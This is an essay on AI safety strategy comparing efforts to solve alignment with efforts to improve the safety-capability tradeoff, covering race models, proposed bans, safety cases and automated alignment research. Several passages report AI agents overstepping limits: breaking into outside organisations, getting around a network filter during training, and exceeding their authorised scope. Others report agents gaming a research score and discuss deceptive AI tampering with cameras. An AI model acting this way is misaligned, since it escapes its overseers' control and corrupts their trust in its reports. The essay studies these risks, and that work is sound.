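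Safety research can backfire in this model. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low and the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most capable version has a risk above about 20%, both states wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, both use the most capable version at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Economists call this risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it could happen with fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have so far held back for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial improvements might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use.

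Making the most dangerous version safer can increase the total risk only if competitors are holding back from that version to begin with, a condition that also appears in the published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If they already use it at every stage, making it safer reduces the risk. The improvement must also be large enough to change what competitors do but too small to offset the risk added by that change. In the case that Stafford and colleagues prove, where the two states are level, the weaker version must be quite safe and neither too likely nor too unlikely to succeed. Risk compensation is more of a danger when enmity is low, because bitter enemies are more likely to be using the riskiest version already. But lower enmity never increases the total risk in the model, and usually reduces it.

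Stafford and colleagues also find that an uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but has a decent chance of winning may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely.

These results all come from simplified models, and neither race model uses data on how often real developers respond this way. Still, the mechanism is simple enough to expect in practice. In the example with four systems, suppose a developer has chosen B, with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90, because D, with a capability of 95 and a safety score of 60, was too dangerous. Researchers then raise D's safety score to 75. This moves the frontier outward, but if the developer then switches to D, the safety score of the system people use falls from 90 to 75.

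A decision-maker who counted everyone's losses might reasonably accept a little more danger for a cure for cancer, and having a better option could only help. But a developer that ignores most of the harm can respond to a better option by making the world less safe. Suppose the developer bears 1% of all losses. A cautious system earns it $4 million and causes an expected loss of $20 million, while a powerful one earns it $10 million and causes an expected loss of $1 billion. It chooses the cautious system, because its share of the larger loss would cancel out the $10 million. If safety research halves the larger loss, the developer nets $5 million from the powerful system and $3.8 million from the cautious one, so it switches, and the world's expected loss rises from $20 million to $500 million. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly warns that selfish actors would accept larger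 gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

Armstrong and colleagues' results are more encouraging for work on the tradeoff. In their model, halving the speed that teams lose by being safe is equivalent to doubling μ. With two teams, enmity of 1 and public knowledge of capabilities, this reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. The result differs from Stafford and colleagues' because teams in this model can't use the improvement to build something more powerful. People who want to improve the tradeoff therefore need to know whether developers will keep the extra safety or give it up for more capability.

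A solution with no alignment tax would do better still. If safety didn't reduce a team's capability, no team would gain by giving it up, and the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model would fall to zero. Carlsmith's definition allows some tax, however, and in a close race even a small one may be more than the leader is willing to accept. Even a solution with no tax protects people only from the developers who use it. If four of five equally capable teams adopted it and the fifth took no precautions, the fifth would be just as fast as the others and win one race in five. That team might not have heard of the method, might not trust a rival's claim that it works, or might want an AI that does something the method prevents. The four that adopted it could also later build systems too capable for the method to control, and they would face the same choice again.

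## What policies are said to follow from each aim?

A solution to alignment protects people only from AI built by developers who use it, so people who want alignment solved first usually want rules that bind every developer. MIRI expects the leading companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment. In 2026 it was calling for all AI development to stop until alignment is solved, which it describes as "the only reasonable response". Elsewhere it asks only for a globally enforced moratorium on superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

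The narrower demand has far more supporters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, as a signatory.

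These conditions differ from MIRI's. Scientists might agree that people could safely control a superintelligence inside a sealed environment without agreeing that anyone had solved alignment. That could satisfy the Statement's first condition but not MIRI's. The Statement's second condition requires public support, so the prohibition would stay in place if researchers solved alignment but most people still didn't want superintelligence.

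### What a ban would prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, describes what such a ban might involve. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and runs above 10^22 would need approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

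To make secret training difficult, the coalition would ban large groups of AI chips outside monitored facilities. The cutoff is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running constantly at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Computation is only a rough stand-in for capability. In the full 2025 text of *An International Agreement*, Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that they would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. Better algorithms also weaken a limit on computation over time. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now could produce an AI that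 would take more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP today. The agreement would therefore also ban research aimed at making general AI more capable.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. Their proposal would hold everyone at a less capable point on the tradeoff frontier until researchers found an option much closer to full safety and full capability together.

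### Who would decide that alignment is solved?

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus or the public has agreed. Scher and colleagues, who are more specific about the evidence, suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that alignment methods for superintelligence work, controls on misuse are strong, and a cautious, globally monitored project is in place to build superintelligence.

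The ban would make some of this evidence hard to get, because researchers could build up a long record of success only with the AI it allowed. As Hubinger warns, success with models people can understand may reveal little about models they can't. Experts might then disagree for decades about whether the methods would work on AI that nobody was allowed to build. Scher and colleagues' monitored project could provide better evidence by raising capability in small steps, but somebody would have to decide that the first step was safe.

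In the 2025 text, governments decide whether to keep or raise the limits. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, must agree unanimously on any change it makes, and each member can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Either government could therefore keep the limits in place even if every scientist thought alignment was solved, and the two together could raise them over the objections of most scientists.

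Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers several other ways to decide. He thinks a good condition should track the true level of risk and be easy to recognize when met, but these requirements usually conflict. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. That addresses the right question, but governments might reject the answer because they worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because their tolerance for risk differed from the experts'.

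A precise test is easier to agree on, but an unsafe system might pass it. Finke gives an example from Zou and colleagues, who offered testers rewards for getting harmful output from an AI. In 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. After they opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Companies that stood to gain from lifting the ban would also have a strong incentive to design systems specifically to pass the test. If the condition were instead a period without AI accidents, Finke points out, people who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident.

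Finke recommends a five-year limit on training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

The two plans differ most when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the limits on training stay where they are unless both leading governments agree to change them. Under Finke's, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that wanted to resume development would only have to reject every proposal to extend it. People who want a ban "until alignment is solved" could still prefer either default, depending on whether they worry more about the ban ending too early, which favors MIRI's, or about it never ending, which favors Finke's.

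### Solving alignment at full speed

The aim of solving alignment has also supported fast development. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued to develop more capable models.

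OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, less than a year into its planned four years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report in *Fortune* that the company never provided the promised computing power. The plan's early failure is evidence about how well a company keeps a safety commitment that competes with its products for resources, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can do alignment research. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, still favours a similar plan at Anthropic.

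Although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, they explain why someone who wants to solve alignment might also want faster AI progress. Researchers need to align AI that is at least as capable as humans, and what they learn from weaker systems may not apply to it. More capable AI could also do some of the alignment research. If both points are right, slowing AI development also slows alignment research, and a pause helps that research much less than its length suggests.

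Scher and colleagues reply that an AI safe enough to trust with the research may not be capable enough to do it quickly, and one that is capable enough may already be dangerous. They accept that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Neither side can cite a decisive test. Existing models can help with parts of alignment research, but GPT-6 Astra did poorly on tasks labelled as safety research, which gives some support to Scher and colleagues' doubts.

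MIRI's history shows how the same aim can lead to different policies. According to its *About MIRI* page, its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within three years, Yudkowsky had realised that alignment would be a problem, and MIRI turned to research on solving it. Its leaders became pessimistic about that research in 2020, and MIRI later moved most of its effort to warning the public and designing restrictions. It still wanted alignment solved, but it began calling for a halt because it no longer expected research to succeed in time.

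### Thresholds, acceptance criteria and safety cases

People who want to manage the tradeoff need a way to decide when a system is safe enough. A risk threshold is a level of risk, or of dangerous capability, above which a developer or regulator forbids the next step. Acceptance criteria are the conditions a system must meet before the developer may go ahead. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

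Suppose a company decides that its coding agent may use the internet only if the chance that it breaks into someone else's computer is below one in a million per task. Testing this directly would take millions of realistic tasks, so the company adopts criteria it can check, such as requiring that a second program approve every connection and catch all 500 attacks in a trial. In its safety case, the company has to explain why meeting these criteria would keep the risk below one in a million. The trial alone isn't enough, because a program that misses one attack in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of catching all 500. The company would also need evidence that the agent rarely attempts an attack.

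A developer can argue that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability or because something prevents it from using that ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls these the intrinsic argument and the control argument. A developer making a control argument also has to show that nobody will remove the restrictions or steal the model's weights. The paper counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests as support for the intrinsic argument. This is a weak point, since a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. Großmann cites research by Dev and colleagues, who found that people can remove safety training from open models fairly easily. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on refusals the way a company running the model on its own computers can.

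The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines these tools. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, for dangers including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. They explain in advance what would make each risk acceptable, leave a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also send regulators a report justifying the decision. Signing is voluntary but is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Each company writes its own criteria, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

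Developers most often make the case for safety shortly before release. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, which would apply much earlier. That year's incidents are a good argument for starting earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, and the Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A safety case written just before release would have come too late for both. A safety case for training is harder to make, however, because the developer has to argue that a model will be safe to train before anyone can test the finished version.

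Thresholds can also limit who uses a system instead of whether it exists. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) distinguishes a capability boundary, the most capable AI that anyone should build, from an accessibility boundary, which narrows access as capability rises. A capability boundary alone would leave every AI below the limit available to everyone, including abilities that some people could use to cause harm. If access were the only limit, vetted users could have an AI that nobody can control. The accessibility boundary deals mostly with misuse, because vetting users does not stop an AI from acting against their wishes.

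### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI has used both kinds of limit. It classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own rules on dangerous capabilities. It released the model anyway, but reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group. In late September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

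This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable release for safety, but weaker evidence that thresholds can bind a company. OpenAI chose the criterion, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could change any of these for its next model. Outsiders could check such a decision more easily if the company published the tests, and how often a model may exceed its instructions in them, before seeing the results.

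Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. After the incident on September 20, OpenAI announced a pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models ("inference" means running a finished model). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

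Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to stop development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, the company still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic therefore did not need the pledge in order to pause, but a short interruption to fix a known fault sets a company back much less than an indefinite stop while competitors catch up, and the old pledge covered both.

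The reason for the exception for competitors is that a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They treat this as a reason for a treaty, whereas Anthropic treated it as a reason to loosen its own policy. The two responses are compatible, because a company could refuse to stop alone and still support a rule that stopped everyone.

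Amodei made a similar proposal in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators could make it harder for a company to ignore warnings like those before the Hugging Face attack, but they would slow a race only if they could also stop a training run or if their findings led to an agreement to slow down.

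Governments had gone less far. On September 29, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The United States and China had just agreed to begin a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They could discuss limits there, but President Trump said in the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

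### Holding back when capability outruns safety

These pauses resemble a general model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum credit to Carlsmith. It compares the capability of the AI people are building with their "safety range", the levels of capability they can currently make safe. Safety research extends this range, risk evaluation is used to locate its limit, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next system would fall outside it.

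Suppose developers can make AI safe up to a capability of 70, their best system is at 64, and the next would be at 75. They should hold back the next system until research has raised the limit to 75. In practice, they also have to measure the limit. If their estimate of 70 could be wrong by 10 points either way, the limit might be as low as 60, and their existing system might already exceed it. Better evaluation could show that the limit is at least 69, which would make the existing system acceptable without any new method for making AI safe.

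People with either aim can accept this model. A safety range that reached superintelligence would be a solution in Carlsmith's sense, as long as people also got the main benefits. Someone who doubts the range will ever reach that far can still use the model to decide about the next system. Both need the ability to hold back, and research can't provide it if competitors refuse to cooperate.

Supporters of the two aims may disagree about when to start restraining AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI even if they don't want to use it yet, because waiting could remove the option. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but a few are enough to run the trained model. Once a dangerous model exists, it is extremely difficult to prove that every copy has been deleted. Systems that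 can't cause a catastrophe themselves may still need restraint if they could help somebody build one that can.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to manage the tradeoff by waiting for signs of danger and then stopping. A developer that discovers its new model is outside the safety range can refuse to release it, but the model still exists and somebody might steal it. The problem is smaller if the threshold leaves a wide margin and applies before training. But such a rule would have to rely on computation or on forecasts of capability, so it would be much closer to MIRI's proposal than to a test before release.

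### Do the policies follow from the aims?

Someone who believes that alignment is impossible could reasonably want a permanent ban. A philosopher writing in the online magazine Persuasion argues that AI will not kill everyone only if it is unable to or chooses not to. He thinks training cannot ensure that it chooses not to, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. An AI that people punish for harmful behaviour might learn to avoid doing harm or only to avoid getting caught. If nothing can ensure that an AI able to kill everyone will choose not to, the only protection left is to keep AI from gaining that ability.

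Großmann also thinks alignment is unsolvable, yet he recommends managing AI permanently. He wants developers and institutions to keep monitoring how AI affects society and deciding which uses to restrict, and to hold the people who deploy agents responsible for what the agents do. For example, if agents flooded a government office with applications, he would have the developers and the office respond together. Yao offers three options in response to his impossibility claims, and limiting capability is only one of them.

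The choice between a ban and management depends on how much harm a failure would do. People can let an unverified AI run and fix problems afterwards if it might overwhelm a government office, but not if it might kill everyone. The impossibility proofs don't show which of these risks a given system poses.

Großmann's strongest practical point is that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people already need. He directs this criticism at MIRI, but halting development doesn't require anyone to put off other work. Scher and colleagues also want governments to use the time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrations of power. The criticism applies better to a company that keeps building while it promises that alignment research will eventually deal with the danger.

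Scher and colleagues object to relying on resilience. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers so strongly that no affordable defence exists. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may need years to repair all the vulnerable software, while an attacker needs only one capable model and one unpatched flaw. This objection supports delay more than it supports either aim, because defenders could use the extra years even if nobody ever solved alignment.

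A slowdown can give both kinds of work more time, but how much of that time is useful depends on what the work requires. Hospitals could spend five more years securing their computers whatever happened to AI, while alignment researchers could use the full five years only if they had enough to learn from existing models. People who aim to solve alignment might therefore disagree about when to pause and for how long. Those who think most of the remaining problems will appear only in more capable models should want a short pause later, when those models exist, but those who think such models would already be too dangerous to build should want a long pause now.

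### An acceptable risk and an undefined finish line

Opponents of managing the tradeoff object that it makes a catastrophic risk seem normal. Scher and colleagues point out that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% extinction risk and would kill millions of times fewer people. They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. A company whose head believes this can still publish thresholds and risk reports that make the project look like ordinary engineering.

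Ordinary engineering standards would be extremely strict here. Yao describes one such standard, the F-N curve, which safety engineers use to set the highest acceptable frequency *F* of an accident that kills *N* people. A common form is *F* × *N*^α ≤ *k*, where *k* is a constant and α is at least 1. If people accept a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten, then with α at 1, *k* is 0.01, and the acceptable chance of killing all eight billion people is about one in 800 billion a year. With α at 2, which treats a large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, the acceptable chance is about a billion times lower.

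This standard would forbid any system with even a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction, which for now would probably amount to a ban on superintelligence. So managing the tradeoff doesn't have to make the risk seem acceptable. The danger lies in how companies turn the threshold into criteria. Nobody can measure a risk of one in 800 billion, so they test for particular capabilities and behaviours instead. A company under competitive pressure can then choose tests that its next model is likely to pass, without stating what chance of catastrophe it accepts.

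Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP without knowing what would justify lifting it, so people who prefer to manage the tradeoff are only partly right when they reply that an end point can't be enforced until someone defines it. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without first agreeing on when larger tests would be safe. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

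Nobody could enforce the promise that the ban will end. A government that expects large benefits from AI may refuse to sign if another government could extend the ban forever, or it may sign and later leave, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke thinks uncertainty about the end of an agreement could keep countries from joining. He would let them withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time.

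Companies that manage the tradeoff are also vague about what would count as safe enough. OpenAI promises to resume training when it is confident in its safeguards but doesn't specify what would make it confident, so outsiders can't hold it to a standard. Finke suggests that companies turn the conditions they already set for releasing a model into conditions that could justify relaxing an international limit. This would be demanding, because a release criterion is usually a test a model must pass, and passing it doesn't show that the model is safe in every other respect. To lift a ban, governments would need criteria that are sufficient for safety, and they would have to believe that those criteria would still work for the more capable models companies would build next.

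## What would researchers do differently under each aim?

Research has to supply any criteria for releasing a model or lifting a ban. Researchers who want to solve alignment look for methods that would still work on AI far more capable than today's. Those who want to improve the tradeoff try to make the next systems safer for a known loss of capability. Many researchers do some of both.

### Looking for the case in which a method fails

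The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is trying to solve alignment. In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, or one too weak to compete with AI from less careful developers. If he finds even one such story, however unlikely, he revises or replaces the method.

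Suppose an AI learns to predict what cameras will show after each action it could take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the actions whose videos they rate highest. This method fails if the AI learns to tamper with the cameras, because faked footage could look better than any real outcome.

Christiano's next version gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. But the main AI might predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, by a method that neither the raters nor their assistants can examine. If people trust those predictions, the AI could tamper with the cameras unnoticed. If they don't, they give up valuable abilities and fall behind their competitors.

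A third version searches only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined this failing because the AI simulated individual atoms and never learned how they relate to anything people care about. He then realised that such a simulation was impossible, since the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But this didn't rule out a less extreme version of the story, so he went back to revising the method.

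ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats the research as a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who looks for counterexamples. The goal is to train an AI that honestly answers straightforward questions, such as whether somebody has tampered with a camera, when it knows the answer. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to play builder, ARC said it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far.

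The game is quick, because thinking of a failure takes much less time than building and testing a system. It can also cover failures nobody has yet observed. However, Christiano admits that he has no precise definition of a plausible story, and a method may pass only because nobody has thought of its flaw. The game also rules out methods that might work in practice. Human feedback fails in the first example, but it has worked well enough on existing models that a researcher working on the tradeoff would keep improving it.

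Christiano guessed at a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He thought that even an unsuccessful search would probably identify simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable. But he saw perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no major insights, so he wanted theoretical and practical work to continue in parallel. Even if the theory succeeded, practical work would be needed to find out whether the safe method required 1.01 times the resources of the unsafe one or 101 times.

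ARC has since turned to estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe without observing one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's own views, describes calculating such rates from the algorithm that a model has learned. For example, suppose a model does something disastrous only when three internal conditions hold at once. If researchers could work out from its weights how often each condition holds, they could multiply the three rates to estimate how often disasters happen. This estimate would be far too low if training had made the conditions tend to occur together. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record such links as they form. Developers could then train the model until the estimated risk was acceptably low.

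This would provide an estimate of very rare failures, which ordinary testing can't, and it would be just as useful to someone mapping the tradeoff. But most of it doesn't exist yet. ARC has an estimator for simple networks that is more efficient than random testing when averaged over many possible settings of the networks' weights. The researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the kind of structure that training creates, and that it has spent very little time on real-world data or on deciding what the AI should be aligned to.

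### Giving the research to AI

Alignment researchers could also build AI that does the research for them, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports an estimate that about 100 people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. The number had grown sixfold by 2025 but was still a small fraction of all AI researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas than people to work on them.

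Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the most detailed test of this plan so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and invented facts, and had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on one failure at a time in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

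The score measured the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 40 to 70 out of 100 closed half the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if the method makes no progress on even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

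According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing a total of 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

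This comparison was generous to the agents. They could test their ideas and use the scores to improve them, but the humans had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

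The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on safety, close to the released model's 72%. But it had already had some alignment training, and its score came from the same automated audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its results. The released model's training also had to address problems outside the ten failures.

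The study does not provide a general solution, because the agents needed a score to improve. New or very rare failures may have no test, and some may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Cheating is another limit. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. These agents made little effort to hide it, but a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

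Much of the remaining work on alignment can't be scored reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI would be especially likely to make undetected mistakes in this kind of work. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will be those reviewers are worst at noticing. Because copies of one model share weaknesses, agreement among them is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent scientists. Greenblatt told *Transformer* that reinforcement learning already discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so would lower their reward.

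### Measuring costs and checking more cases

The agents in Chen's study were also pushing the tradeoff frontier outward, since their methods had to make a model safer without clearly making it less capable. But the study treated capability as pass or fail. Someone mapping the tradeoff would report how much each method, including the rejected ones, reduced capability, because a developer might accept a two-point drop in mathematics scores for a large reduction in deception.

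Ideally, developers would know how much a safeguard will reduce a large model's performance before they train it. A company that finds out only afterwards that a safeguard makes its model 30% slower has already spent the money and may be tempted to drop the safeguard. Young's proposed test across model sizes could provide some warning. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict whether a safety method will work before anyone tries it, and looking for short, cheap experiments that predict the results of long ones. These forecasts would still be extrapolations, so they could miss a loss that appears only in the largest models.

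Another kind of project would let people prove things about a system in more situations. Agarwal's partial guarantees suggest looking, for instance, at components small enough to check exactly. Suppose an AI agent can send email only through a simple program that accepts addresses from an approved list. Engineers may be able to prove that this program never sends a message to any other address, whatever the agent tells it to do. They could then try to prove something about attachments, and later about the agent's access to files. The agent might still be misaligned, and it could still leak data through a website. But each new proof would rule out one way of causing harm, and engineers could measure how many legitimate messages the email restriction blocked.

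### What a safety claim leaves out

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs different standards of evidence from capability research. Capability researchers show what a system can do, but safety researchers have to show what it cannot be made to do, even by people trying to make it fail. For example, one successful attack proves that a model can help somebody break into a computer, while a thousand refusals don't prove that nobody can make it help, because the next wording might work.

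Safety researchers also have to care more about the worst case than the average. Navaie treats this as a separate requirement, since a study can meet one and not the other. For example, if one of 100 attacks on a model works every time and the rest always fail, a paper could accurately report an average success rate of 1%, but anyone who learns the successful attack can use it whenever they like.

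Navaie proposes eight principles, including publishing failed experiments, having an independent team try to break any major safety claim, and stating the conditions under which a result holds. A researcher citing Chen's study, for example, might say that a method reduced deception in a two-billion-parameter model on certain tests, and that nobody knows whether the effect survives extensive further training. A developer could use that information to decide what to test next.

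In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in some depth and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding. Replications also usually come after publication, so a new paper can rarely cite one, which partly explains why the study found none. An outside team could still test a claim before publication, but none of the ten papers mentioned such a test.

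The principles wouldn't certify any system as safe, and Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests could do that for a general-purpose AI. But the principles would make it easier to see which points on a tradeoff curve rest on good evidence. They would be at least as important for a claimed solution, because people might rely on it when they build a system they have to get right.

### Three things called alignment

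Researchers can also disagree about which project is best because they use "alignment" for different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three: making AI reliably do the tasks people give it, making sure AI doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends such as discrimination or misinformation, and preventing AI from taking over.

Their example of a conflict is work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. Reducing hallucinations makes a model more reliable and limits misinformation, which helps with the first two goals. But it also makes the model more competent, and a power-seeking AI is more dangerous if it is competent. Jha and colleagues want researchers to specify which goal a project serves, so that policymakers don't mistake progress on one for progress on all three. They don't conclude that people should leave hallucinations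 alone.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a model that reports facts accurately could also be easier to supervise. The distinction still helps in choosing projects. Chen's ten failures include invented facts, social bias and power seeking, which belong mainly to different goals. The average score across all ten could improve while power seeking got worse. When Sonnet 5 worked on all ten together, Chen and colleagues avoided this by rejecting any method that made any of the ten significantly worse.

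### Comparing two projects

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. The first tries to solve alignment and has a 5% chance of removing 10 percentage points of the risk, or 0.5 points on average. The second tries to improve the tradeoff between safety and capability and has a 60% chance of removing 1 point, or 0.6 points on average. The second looks slightly better, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

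| Assumptions | Attempt at a solution | Improvement to the tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The solution has a 7% chance of success | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| New models make the improvement useless halfway through the period of risk | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The solution arrives halfway through the period of risk | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Adoption covers 40% of the risk for the solution and 90% for the improvement | 0.20 | 0.54 |
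| 7% chance of success, improvement lasts half the period, adoption as above | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The two rows about timing assume the risk is spread evenly over the period. If most of the risk comes at the end, when AI is most capable, a late solution loses little of its value, but a short-lived improvement loses nearly all of it.

The chance of success is the hardest figure to estimate. Nobody has solved alignment before, so researchers have no record to help them tell a 5% chance from a 7% chance, and that difference is enough to change the ranking. They can learn more about adoption, for example by asking developers what tradeoffs they would accept, and about how long an improvement lasts, by testing old methods on new models.

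The calculation so far also leaves out the value of failed attempts. Suppose a failed attempt at a solution has a 20% chance of finding a hard case that persuades developers to be more careful, and this removes 1 point of risk. That adds 0.19 points (95% × 20% × 1), raising the project's original value to 0.69. An improvement could also have negative value if developers respond by building something more dangerous, as they do in some cases of Stafford and colleagues' model.

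### Dividing the effort

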